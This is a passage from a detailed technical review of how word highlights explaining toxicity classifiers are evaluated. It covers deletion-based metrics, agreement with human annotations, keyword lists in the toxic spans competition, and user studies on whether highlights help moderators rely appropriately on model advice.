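normalized sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / N

normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / N

Both measures are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the example, N is 0.94, so the keyword highlight has a normalized sufficiency of 0.59. Another classifier might give 0.60 even to a blank comment. N would then be 0.39, and the normalized sufficiency of "clown" would be 0, because the word adds nothing to the prediction for a blank comment.

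The same human marks also scored differently with different classifiers. In five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the comparison, than for logistic regression or a random forest. Their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and far lower for the simpler models. Because these scores depend on both the highlight and the classifier, a developer comparing keyword highlights from a logistic regression with full highlights from a neural network should test both on the classifier whose score the moderators will see.

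Random highlights are another useful baseline. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of film reviews by importance using several methods, then averaged sufficiency and comprehensiveness each over highlights of five lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. Random rankings scored 0.33 for sufficiency and 0.06 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.09 and 0.19. Attention weights, which a network assigns to words as it processes a text, scored 0.10 and 0.13.

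The order changed when DeYoung and colleagues compared the same rankings with the words people had marked. Attention scored 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while LIME scored 0.28, barely above the 0.26 for random rankings.

### Unnatural inputs and unmarked context

Deleting words can leave a text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Without "clown", the example comment begins "You are a. The date in paragraph two is wrong." If the probability falls, it may be because "clown" was evidence or because the sentence is now broken.

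Replacing words with a neutral marker instead of deleting them seems to make little difference. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens found that the sufficiency scores from the two procedures had correlations of 0.94 for BERT and 0.83 for Pythia, a small language model. This doesn't show that either procedure is sound, because both leave the classifier with fragments. Methods that fill the gaps with plausible words, such as sampling and occlusion, reduce the problem but need many more runs.

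The researchers mainly asked whether sufficiency identifies marks that help a model learn. They trained four small transformers on six datasets with human marks, both with and without an extra penalty that steered each model's attention toward the marked words. If a sufficiency near zero meant especially informative marks, the penalty should have helped most on the datasets with such scores. They found no reliable relationship. The clearest sign of one was BERT's correlation of −0.49, which was in the expected direction but came from only six datasets and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

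For individual texts, the pattern tended to be the opposite, with the models more often right where sufficiency was high, meaning where the unmarked words mattered most. This is partly because Kamp and colleagues calculated sufficiency from the probability of the correct label. If removing the unmarked words lowers that probability by more than 0.5, it must have been above 0.5 for the whole text, so in a task with two labels the prediction was right.

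One suggested name for sufficiency is "contextual impact", because it depends on how the unmarked words interact with the marked ones. In one film review, the phrase "the greatest family-oriented" on its own led to a higher probability of a positive label than the full text did. The unmarked words had lowered the probability, so sufficiency was negative. In moderation, a negative value would mean that the rest of the comment made it look less toxic, which its author might want to cite in an appeal.

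These results mainly concern human highlights used as training data. Sufficiency may still work as a check on whether a classifier could have reached its decision from the highlighted words. But the results mean that a sufficiency score near zero is weak evidence of a strong highlight, since the unmarked text may have been neutral.

### Agreement by word and by phrase

Comparing highlights with human marks avoids deletion, but it requires deciding what counts as a match. At the word level, precision is the share of highlighted words that people also marked, and recall is the share of people's marked words that the highlight includes. F1 again combines the two. Carton and colleagues (2018) used a more lenient phrase-level version, which counts a whole passage as found if the highlight includes any word of it.

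The table shows results on 540 comments. The settings, including the keyword cutoff, were chosen using another 549 comments, so the low word recall of the keyword highlights is not due to a carelessly chosen keyword list.

| Highlights | Word precision | Word recall | Word F1 | Phrase precision | Phrase recall | Phrase F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword (logistic regression) | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
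| LIME on a recurrent network | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Selector and predictor | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| The same, with a low default score | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a low default score and an adversary | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Average student | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The keyword highlights have the worst word F1 in the table, but their phrase F1 is better than that of every other automatic method, including the adversarial model. This is because the students tended to mark whole phrases. For example, the majority marked all of "Get a job, you hippie s***bag". A keyword highlight that contains only the last word recovers one of the six marked words, but it finds the only marked phrase.

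If people marked both insults in the example comment, the keyword highlight, "clown", would have a word recall of 1/12, and the partial highlight, "You are a clown", would have a word recall of 4/12. Phrase recall, the lenient measure, would be 1/2 for both. It may still be more relevant to a moderator who only needs to find each attack, while word recall matters more to an author who has to rewrite the comment.

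DeYoung and colleagues use a stricter rule for passages. They divide the number of words that two passages share by the number of words that appear in either, and count a match only if the result exceeds 0.5. "Clown" scores 1/4 against "You are a clown", so it doesn't match, but "are a clown" scores 3/4 and does. On film reviews, highlights from a version of Lei and colleagues' model, trained without human marks, had an F1 of 0.32 when scored word by word and 0.01 under this rule.

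The 2018 table also shows the separate effects of the two changes to Lei and colleagues' design. The low default score mainly raised word precision, from 0.38 to 0.48. Adding the adversary then raised word recall from 0.49 to 0.58 without lowering precision. All three versions classified equally well, with an F1 of 0.77.

The adversarial model scored close to the average student, whose word F1 against the majority of the other students was only 0.55. The students agreed modestly on individual words (0.41), so a much higher score would partly mean that a model had learned this group's preferences.

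### Word lists in the toxic spans competition

Keyword methods look much stronger in the 2021 competition on marking toxic passages. The competition scored systems by character-level F1 on each post, averaged over all posts and shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. The table combines results from the overview by Pavlopoulos and colleagues with details from *HITSZ-HLT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) by Zhu, Lin and colleagues, who built both the winning system and the best word list.

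| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 12 |
| General list of 551 abusive words | 33 |
| General list of 2,989 abusive words | 51 |
| Best explanation of a classifier trained on whole-comment labels | 60 |
| List of 119 words learned from marked passages | 65 |
| Median team | 68 |
| Winning system | 71 |

Zhu and colleagues built their list from words that had more than half of their occurrences inside toxic passages. The list had higher precision than the winning system, 77 against 75, but lower recall, 82 against 90. Adding synonyms from a dictionary nearly doubled the list's length and raised recall to 84, but precision fell to 73 and the overall score dropped by about one point.

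Most of the passages people marked were single words, which explains much of this success. The average passage in the test data was eight characters long, and a keyword highlight can match a passage that short exactly. Longer passages were less common and depended more on context.

The learned list also had an advantage over the explanation methods, because Zhu and colleagues built it from posts with marked passages. Word lists built without such marks did worse. One team's list, derived only from whole-comment labels, scored 42, while the best explanation of a classifier trained on the same kind of labels scored 60. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports similar scores for simple lists: 33 for hate words, and 42 after adding every word with negative sentiment.

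Posts with no marked passage complicate these scores. A system receives full credit for such a post if it marks nothing, and no credit otherwise. Such posts made up about 20% of the test data, so a system that never marked anything would have scored about 20, more than the random baseline.

A learned list also works poorly on posts from another site. Schouten and colleagues used Zhu's method to build one list from the competition data and another from HateXplain. On the toxic competition posts, the first list scored 60 and the second scored 14. A BERT model that learned to mark passages scored 64 when trained on the competition data and 26 when trained on HateXplain. The best of four general word lists, which was not fitted to either dataset, scored 46. The general lists' lead over BERT trained on the other dataset was smaller on HateXplain, where the best list scored 47 and BERT scored 43.

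Some of the lists' errors are easy to fix. The program searched for strings of letters, so it found "ho" and "lame" in "somehow blame him". Matching whole words would prevent this, but not the false alarms from words that are only sometimes abusive. One of the general lists marked something in more than 60% of the harmless HateXplain posts. Showing keyword highlights only on comments the classifier has already flagged would be sensible.

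Schouten and colleagues examined a sample of apparent errors and considered the human marks themselves doubtful in 41% of the cases from HateXplain and 24% of those from the competition.

### Merging the marks of several people

Before scoring a highlight, researchers usually merge several people's marks into one reference, and the merging method can affect which style scores highest. Suppose one person marks only "clown" in the example comment, another marks "You are a clown", and a third marks both insults. The intersection contains the words all three marked, the majority version contains those at least two marked, and the union contains those anyone marked. The table shows each style's word F1 against each version.

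| Highlight | Intersection: "clown" | Majority: "You are a clown" | Union: both insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Partial | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Full | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each style is perfect by one standard and poor by another, even though the comment, the highlights and the annotators' marks stay the same. A fourth option is to weight each word by the share of annotators who marked it, which preserves their disagreement. "Clown" would have a weight of 1, the rest of the first insult 0.67, and the closing insult 0.33.

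Merging also affects the deletion measures. Kamp and colleagues found that the union of the HateXplain marks was more sufficient than the intersection for all four of their models. This is expected, because the union contains every word of the intersection and usually more.

Muscato and colleagues tested majority, union and graded marks on HateXplain and on Portuguese Instagram comments. For one model on the Portuguese comments, word F1 was 0.75 with majority marks, 0.56 with the union and 0.66 with one form of graded marks. For another model on HateXplain, a score for overlap between passages rose from 0.14 with majority marks to 0.50 with the union, while word F1 rose only from 0.50 to 0.53.

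They conclude that graded and union marks generally give better results, but the Portuguese figures show that this does not always hold. The comparison also changes several things at once, because they retrained the models on each version of the marks and the graded versions also used graded labels for the whole text. Each result comes from a single random seed, so small differences may be noise. On HateXplain, a model trained on randomly sampled words had the highest overlap score, 0.56, while the same design trained on majority marks scored 0.54.

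Their models that did better on sufficiency also tended to do better on comprehensiveness, so a developer may not have to choose between the two. The scores had correlations of −0.52 on HateXplain and −0.74 on the Portuguese comments, which they describe as a trade-off. But the correlations are negative because lower scores are better for sufficiency and higher scores are better for comprehensiveness. On the Portuguese comments, the same model had the best score on both.

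People also disagree when they rate highlights directly. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate highlights for 40 HateXplain posts from 1 to 5. For a sarcastic post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, ratings of whether the highlight made sense ranged from 1 to 4. The raters also judged whether each highlight reflected what had influenced the model, but they could not observe this because they saw only the text, the highlight and the predicted label.

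## Testing whether highlights help people use the model's advice

A highlight can pass every automatic check without helping a moderator decide. Researchers test whether it helps by giving people a model's advice with and without highlights and comparing their decisions. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

To test whether highlights help people use a model's advice, researchers need to report separately what people do when the model is right and when it is wrong. Overall accuracy isn't enough. Suppose a classifier judges 80 of 100 comments correctly. A moderator who accepts every verdict gets 80 right but catches none of the model's errors. A more careful moderator might accept 68 of the correct verdicts and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, which also gives 80 right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points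 out that the same gain in accuracy can come from adopting good advice more often or from distinguishing it better from bad advice.

### The 2020 toxicity experiment

In an experiment published in 2020, Carton and colleagues directly compared full, partial and keyword highlights. Participants read Wikipedia comments and guessed what share of people would call each one toxic: under 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, or over 75%. Asking about other people's opinions gave a subjective question a correct answer. Using four bands instead of two made the task harder and left more room for improvement.

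The classifier chose the right band for 86% of ordinary comments, which would have left people little to correct. Carton and colleagues argued that highlights are useful only if they lead people to overturn the model's mistakes more often than its correct predictions, so the sample needed many mistakes. They chose 96 comments in two sets of 48. Each set had 12 comments from each band, six that the classifier got right and six that it got wrong.

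Choosing comments this way can also select mislabeled ones. Each original label came from as few as ten workers, so the classifier may have been right about some of its apparent errors. Carton and colleagues therefore had 108 new workers rate the comments, 54 per set. They recruited both these raters and the participants who would later predict the raters' opinions from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rater earned $1.50, plus $0.50 for each of two attention checks they passed. The researchers discarded the ratings of three people who failed both.

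Under the new labels, the classifier was right about only 37.5% of the comments instead of the intended 50%. Some of its apparently correct predictions had probably depended on noisy labels too.

The main experiment had 480 participants, 80 in each of six conditions, and each person judged one set of 48 comments. One group saw only the comments, one also saw full highlights, and one also saw the classifier's predictions. The other three groups saw the comments with predictions and either full, partial or keyword highlights. The instructions said that the algorithm was meant to mark toxic content in red and that its predictions were "not entirely reliable".

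Participants earned $1.25 plus five cents for each correct answer. This phase had no attention checks, because they would have pushed people to read every word and could have hidden any time the highlights saved.

Carton and colleagues planned five comparisons. They compared the prediction alone and the full highlight alone each against no help, the prediction with a full highlight against the prediction alone, and the partial and keyword styles each against the full style. They used two-sided t-tests and adjusted the p-values for the number of tests, aiming to keep false discoveries to 5% of the significant results.

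### Accuracy, agreement and time

| Condition | Accuracy | Agreement with classifier | Rated too low | Rated too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.375 | – | 0.396 | 0.229 | – |
| No help | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 |
| Full highlight only | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 |
| Prediction only | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlight | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 |
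| Prediction and partial highlight | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keyword highlight | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 |

The paper calls the two error columns false negative and false positive rates. In every row, these rates and the accuracy add up to 1, apart from rounding, so they appear to be the shares of all answers that put a comment in too low or too high a band, respectively.

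No style of highlight improved people's accuracy. When people saw the model's prediction, their accuracy was 0.525 without a highlight and between 0.518 and 0.526 with one, and none of the differences tested was close to significant. People with no help were the most accurate, at 0.544, but their lead over people who saw only the prediction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51).

Seeing the prediction raised people's agreement with the classifier from 0.432 to 0.535. Agreement rose for both right and wrong predictions, so people's accuracy gains on comments the classifier had judged correctly and their losses on the others roughly canceled out. Adding a full highlight left agreement almost unchanged at 0.533. The highlights had no measurable effect on appropriate reliance.

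The highlights did save time. Seeing a prediction added 1.7 seconds per comment (p = 0.045), presumably because people had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and a full highlight removed this delay (p = 0.032). Keyword highlights were about as fast as full ones. Partial highlights were slightly slower, but not significantly. When Carton and colleagues excluded 22 participants with unusually low accuracy, the delay from the prediction was no longer significant (p = 0.067), but the time saved by the highlight still was (p = 0.041).

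Professional moderators may save less time. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with real moderators in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. Moderators often ignored generic explanations, which did not change their speed, but structured explanations reduced their decision time by 7.4%.

### Why an unmarked comment looks harmless

The full highlight without a prediction had the clearest effect on people's errors. The share of answers that were too low rose from 27.6% to 35.3% (p = 0.004), and the share that were too high fell from 17.9% to 13.3% (p = 0.034). Over 48 comments, that is nearly four more underestimates and about two fewer overestimates.

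The likely reason is that this network marks little or nothing when its score is low. Participants knew that the algorithm was meant to mark toxic content, so a comment without any red looked harmless. But the lack of red could also mean that the network had missed the abuse, as it often did in this sample, where it rated 39.6% of the comments too low.

Highlights also tended to make people agree less with predictions of toxicity and more with predictions that a comment was harmless. Someone who sees "You are a clown" in red next to a very high toxicity prediction can decide that the insult is mild and choose a lower band. When nothing is highlighted, a skeptical reader has no particular words to dispute.

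Carton and colleagues attribute the missed toxicity to people concentrating on the marked words and neglecting the rest. The lower agreement with toxic predictions suggests that people may also see a few words in red as weak support for a high score. Both would lower people's ratings, and the results do not show how much each contributed.

Partial highlights could make the problem worse, since they leave some insults unmarked on purpose. Answers were too low slightly more often with partial highlights (35.7%) than with full ones (33.7%), but a gap this small could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The researchers suggest that showing no highlight may sometimes be better if time is not a concern, because moderators then have to work through any disagreement with the classifier themselves.

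### Are keyword highlights good enough?

The experiment found no advantage for the sophisticated highlights. Carton and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that simple methods, even word lists, can be just as effective as sophisticated ones if they are tuned to catch as much relevant content as possible. The experiment doesn't establish this, though it would be useful to know because a word list takes much less work to build and much less computation to run than a network with an adversary.

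The experiment had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in accuracy, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. To show that two styles are equally good, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then check that the confidence interval excludes differences of that size. The paper reports no such test.

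If answers varied as much as in the pilot study, the design implies a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points for the difference between two conditions. The 95% interval for keyword highlights compared with full ones would then run from roughly 4 points worse to 3 points better.

Even this interval is too narrow for the comments where the style of highlight could matter. The classifier predicted that about half of the comments were nontoxic, and it would have highlighted little or nothing in those, whatever the style. If the styles differ only on the other half, the interval for that half is twice as wide, from about 8 points worse to 6 points better.

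The comparison between full and partial highlights is weaker still, because the two differ only when the network marks several passages. If 29% of the roughly 24 marked comments in each set contained more than one attack, as in the students' sample, the highlights would differ on only about seven comments. If full highlights improved accuracy by 20 points on those seven, the average over all 48 comments would rise by only 3 points, which the experiment would probably not have detected.

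The task may also have hidden a benefit of highlights. A highlight shows where an insult is but not how many people would object to it. A participant could find both insults in a comment, correctly consider it toxic, and still choose "50% to 75%" when the answer was "over 75%". Carton and colleagues suggest this is one reason highlights didn't improve accuracy. A moderator's decision to keep or remove a comment might depend more on finding every insult.

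The experiment also didn't test their condition about tuning, since it included only one set of keyword highlights. An operator who already has a word list can reasonably keep it until there is better evidence, but it may not work as well on insults without offensive words.

### A sample that would separate the styles

Carton and colleagues recognized that they had not chosen comments for which the styles produce different highlights, and suggested that future studies do so. The table shows four types of comment such a study could include, with invented examples and the highlights each style should produce.

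| Type of comment | Example | Full | Partial | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several insults | "You are a clown. Nobody with a working brain would write this." | Both sentences | "You are a clown" | "clown" |
| Insult without an offensive word | "Nobody with a working brain would write this." | Whole sentence | Whole sentence | Nothing |
| Offensive word in a harmless comment | "The clown at the party was great." | Nothing | Nothing | "clown" |
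| One-word insult | "Clown!" | "Clown" | "Clown" | "Clown" |

The one-word insults are a control. If the highlight styles produce different results on those, something other than the marked words is responsible. For each type of comment, half of those selected should be ones the classifier got right and half ones it got wrong. New workers should label the comments after they are selected, as in 2020.

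Participants would decide whether to remove each comment. If a comment contains several insults, one may be enough to justify removal, so a partial highlight may help with that decision as much as a full one. The researchers should therefore also ask participants to list everything the comment's author would have to change.

Overall, the classifier should be about as accurate as the participants. In 2020 it was much less accurate, so ignoring it was a good strategy. The researchers would also need more participants or more comments to analyze each type separately. A sample built this way would differ greatly from ordinary traffic, so an operator could then weight the results by how common each type is on the site.

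### Highlights and more accurate models

Highlights have appeared much more helpful in some other experiments. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, among other tasks. The table compares accuracy in these experiments with accuracy in the toxicity experiment.

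| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with prediction | People with prediction and highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51% | 87% | 62% | 73% |
| Sentiment of beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 82% | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| Toxicity, full highlights (Carton and colleagues) | 54% | 38% | 53% | 52% |

Highlights clearly raised people's accuracy only for the hotel reviews, where the model was far more accurate than people. Lai and Tan used keyword highlights, which marked the ten words in each review with the largest weights in a linear classifier, using darker shades for larger weights. In each condition, 80 people judged 20 reviews each.

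Much of the improvement came from greater agreement with the model. People who saw the prediction and the highlight agreed with it on 78.7% of reviews. If they had accepted that share of its verdicts at random, regardless of whether they were right, their accuracy would have been:

0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13% = 71.2%

Their actual accuracy was 72.5%, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing which verdicts to accept.

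Lai and Tan also tried highlighting random words. People then agreed with the model 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than when they saw the prediction alone. By the same arithmetic, that would give an accuracy of about 67%, compared with 62% for the prediction alone, even though the highlights contained no useful information. The real highlights increased agreement further, so people did get something from the words themselves. But an operator who saw only the rise in accuracy could conclude that the highlights helped people understand the prediction when they had only persuaded people to accept it.

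Telling people that the model was 87% accurate, without showing any highlights, raised their accuracy to 74.6%. They would have done much better by accepting every verdict from the model.

### Highlights and equally accurate models

Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing reviews on which the model was about as accurate as people. They used 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, and the model classified 42 of each set correctly. About 100 people in each condition judged all 50 reviews in a set and learned after each answer whether it was correct. The baseline was the model's prediction with a confidence score, which is harder to improve on than a prediction alone.

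This basic help raised accuracy on the beer reviews from 82% to 89%, better than either people or the model alone. Also highlighting the words that LIME identified as supporting the prediction did not raise accuracy further (88%, p = 0.24). The result was the same for the book reviews.

The averages combined opposite effects. For beer reviews, highlights made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, they improved accuracy by about 5% even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on books were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less. The results for wrong predictions come from only eight reviews in each collection, so a few unusual reviews could have affected them considerably.

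In a pilot study, people accepted fewer wrong predictions when evidence for both sentiments was highlighted than when only one side was, but highlighting both helped less when the model was right. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive version that showed both sides only when the model's confidence was below its median. Seven of the model's eight errors in each collection were among these less confident predictions. People agreed with them less, as intended, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly, possibly because people can doubt a prediction without knowing the right answer.

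They also had a researcher choose one short, convincing passage for each sentiment to replace LIME's scattered phrases in the adaptive version. These passages resemble partial highlights. Accuracy did not change significantly for either collection, so the highlights probably didn't fail only because LIME chose poor words.

### Keywords as a guide to when to trust the model

Keywords can also help people use a classifier without explaining its individual decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) asked people to choose words that identify comments on which the classifier is reliable. If they choose "idiot", the system reports comments that contain the word and that the classifier predicts are toxic. Reddit's AutoModerator, by contrast, can report every comment that contains a listed word.

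The 240 crowd-workers searched for words, looked at comments that contained them, and chose at least ten rules each. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind the classifier was trained on, and half with Reddit comments, on which it did much worse. One group saw only the classifier's predictions, a second also saw context-sensitive highlights, and a third saw both plus a list of the 15 words highlighted most often. A fourth group wrote AutoModerator-style rules without help from the classifier.

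The measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On both sites, combining the classifier with the chosen words gave higher precision than the classifier alone. The combination also beat the manual rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit.

The rule "you" shows why combining a keyword with the classifier can work. The keyword alone would be useless because it occurs in so many polite comments. With the classifier, it was one of the most productive rules on Wikipedia, because the classifier was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

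Highlights did not significantly improve the rules on either site. People wrote rules faster with the list of 15 words than with predictions alone, but on Reddit the list made their sets of rules less precise. One cause may have been a common swear word on the list, which was a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia but often harmless on Reddit. More than half of the people who had the classifier's help chose that word as a rule for Reddit, but it was not among the ten most popular manual rules there.

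Lai and colleagues suggest that the highlights may have been too scattered across the search results to have much effect. They also note that moderators know their own sites better than crowd-workers do and might choose better words. Real moderators have reason to care about precision. When the researchers ran a version of their classifier on one Reddit forum, its moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

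### Evidence since 2023

Newer research has not overturned these results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but predictions with explanations helped no more than predictions alone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, since explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong advice in several studies but reduced overreliance in others.

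The pattern from the beer reviews also appeared with language models. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlights the facts in the question and in its answer that support its reasoning, and people judge whether the answer is correct. Highlights reduced the average time they took from about 62 seconds to 47. People became better at recognizing correct answers but worse at catching wrong ones. Half of the answers in the test were wrong, so the harm would be smaller for a model that is usually right.

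*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that did not involve highlights, but its analysis would also suit a test of them. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a nonsignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The paper treats the gap as a sign of overreliance. This is weaker evidence of harm than the beer reviews provide, since people did not become less accurate when the model was wrong.

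Longer written explanations can also persuade people for the wrong reasons. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 124 people classify the political leaning of news articles before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. The odds of changing an answer were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. People also became more confident whether or not GPT-4's label matched the reference label. However, the reference labels describe publishers rather than individual articles, so some of GPT-4's apparent errors may have been reasonable.

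People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people rated explanations from a fake-review detector. They preferred written explanations to highlighted words and found the written ones more understandable and persuasive. The study did not measure whether people relied on the detector appropriately, and a more persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict could do more harm.

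Written explanations have improved decisions on some tasks. *BiasX* (2023) reports that they helped people recognize subtly toxic posts. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations from language models led to the best accuracy and recovery from errors on logic problems from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had found no significant benefit from expert-written explanations on problems from the same test.

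The results may be mixed partly because explanations help most when people can check them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research in which being able to independently verify a claim predicted reliance better than the presence of an explanation. A moderator can judge a marked insult, but a hotel guest who sees "my" marked in a review can't tell whether the word is a sign of deception.

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used people's input on a small sample to predict which words they would consider relevant to a review's sentiment, then gave those words priority in the highlights. Two experiments with 118 and 161 participants found evidence that this reduced overreliance when the model was wrong. Some of the benefits came from letting participants give their own input. Because the selection follows readers' views, it may give less prominence to words that influenced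 the model, which would make the highlights less faithful.

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. In the toxicity experiment, the comment, prediction and highlight appeared together, and Carton and colleagues thought that asking for an initial decision first might reduce the prediction's influence. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think before accepting advice. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, and the benefits were larger on average for people who enjoy thinking hard. For moderators, an extra decision on every comment could cancel the time saving, which was the one clear benefit of highlights in the toxicity experiment.

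## Setting how much of the text to mark

In the toxicity experiment, partial highlights did about as well as full ones, but the two were identical whenever the network marked only one passage. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much of a text to mark. Other researchers have studied this more directly, using film reviews, product reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. How much to mark depends heavily on whether readers can also see the unmarked text.

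### Fixing the share of marked words

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, built LimitedInk, a model that lets the developer choose what share of a text to highlight. As in Lei and colleagues' design, one network selects words and another predicts the label from those words alone. LimitedInk aims to select exactly k words, where k is the chosen share of the text, whereas a penalty per word only discourages long highlights, so their length varies from text to text.

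The selector, a version of BERT, scores each word in light of the words around it. A selector that scored each word separately might mark "life affirming" in the phrase "not life affirming" and miss the "not". During training, LimitedInk makes k random draws of one word each, favoring high-scoring words, and combines the draws into a highlight. At this stage, each word's mark can take any value between 0 and 1, so training can adjust it gradually.

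Two penalties then shape the highlight:

penalty = λ₁ × (sum of the differences between neighboring marks) + λ₂ × (distance from the target length)

LimitedInk calculates the distance from the target length by sorting the marks from lowest to highest and comparing them with a list of n − k zeros followed by k ones, where n is the number of words in the text and k is the target. For example, if a five-word text has a target of two words and sorted marks of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the target list is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and the distance is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. The other penalty favors unbroken phrases, much like Lei and colleagues' penalty for breaks.

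On film reviews, LimitedInk reached an F1 of 0.90 using half of the words, compared with 0.91 for a model that received the full text. Without the penalty for broken phrases, its F1 fell to 0.81, so keeping phrases together helped the classifier too. The best share of words to mark ranged from 30% to 50% across the five datasets that Shen and colleagues tested.

Marking a fixed share of the text makes sense for film reviews, since nearly every review contains an opinion, but it works poorly for moderation. At 10%, LimitedInk would mark about two words of the 19-word example comment, which contains 12 words of insults. If the same comment also included 300 words of polite discussion, LimitedInk would mark about 32 words, at least 20 of them harmless. It would also mark words in a comment with no abuse.

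A maximum is safer than a quota because it lets the selector mark nothing in a harmless comment. One of the older methods that Shen and colleagues used for comparison sets a maximum by adding a penalty of λ × max(0, share marked − α), which is zero until the highlight exceeds a share α of the text.

### When readers see only the marked words

To test how highlight length affects people, Shen and colleagues chose 100 film reviews that LimitedInk had classified correctly. They trained a separate version of the model for each of five lengths, from 10% to 50% of the words. Crowd-workers saw only the marked words, with ellipses of random length in place of the rest, so they couldn't tell how long the review was. The workers guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

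People guess better when they see more words, whichever words those are. The researchers therefore made a control version of each highlight from randomly chosen passages, with the same number of words and the usual number of separate passages for that length. They also divided the workers into ten groups so that nobody saw the same review twice, since a worker could otherwise have pieced it together from several highlights. In all, 110 workers completed 1,169 assignments, each with five reviews, one at each length.

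At 10% of the text, people were right 61% of the time with the model's highlights and 63% of the time with random words. The model's highlights did better than random words at every greater length. The table shows people's F1 scores for recognizing negative and positive reviews.

| Share of words shown | Negative, model's highlights | Negative, random words | Positive, model's highlights | Positive, random words |
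|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the shortest highlights are not the best for human understanding, and suggest that people have most of the information they need once around 40% of the text is marked. Earlier research on these reviews had mostly marked 10% to 30%. The gains shrink after 40%, but the paper reports no test of where they level off.

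The result at 10% is weaker than it looks. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference between the two kinds of highlight (p = 0.02), but their test compares the labels people chose, coded as 1 for positive and 2 for negative, rather than how often those labels were right. Two equally accurate groups could differ on this test if one guessed "positive" more often. The reported standard deviations, 0.71 and 0.54, are also larger than answers of 1 and 2 alone could produce, so the test probably included the form's third option, for a blank review.

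A rough calculation suggests the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Each assignment contained one review at 10%, so there were about 1,169 judgments at that length. If half of them were based on random words, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 2-point gap. The study suggests that very short highlights were no more useful than random words, but it is weaker evidence that they were worse.

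The model had classified every review in the study correctly, so the results cannot show whether highlights of any length reveal its errors. The workers also never saw the model's prediction, so the study did not test whether they would accept or reject its advice.

### When the rest of the text stays visible

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, left the whole text on the screen. Their workers answered one of three questions:

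- Does this abstract describe a study involving people aged 60 or over? (135 abstracts)
- Does this abstract describe a study involving technology for online social interaction? (150 abstracts)
- Is this Amazon review about a book? (400 reviews)

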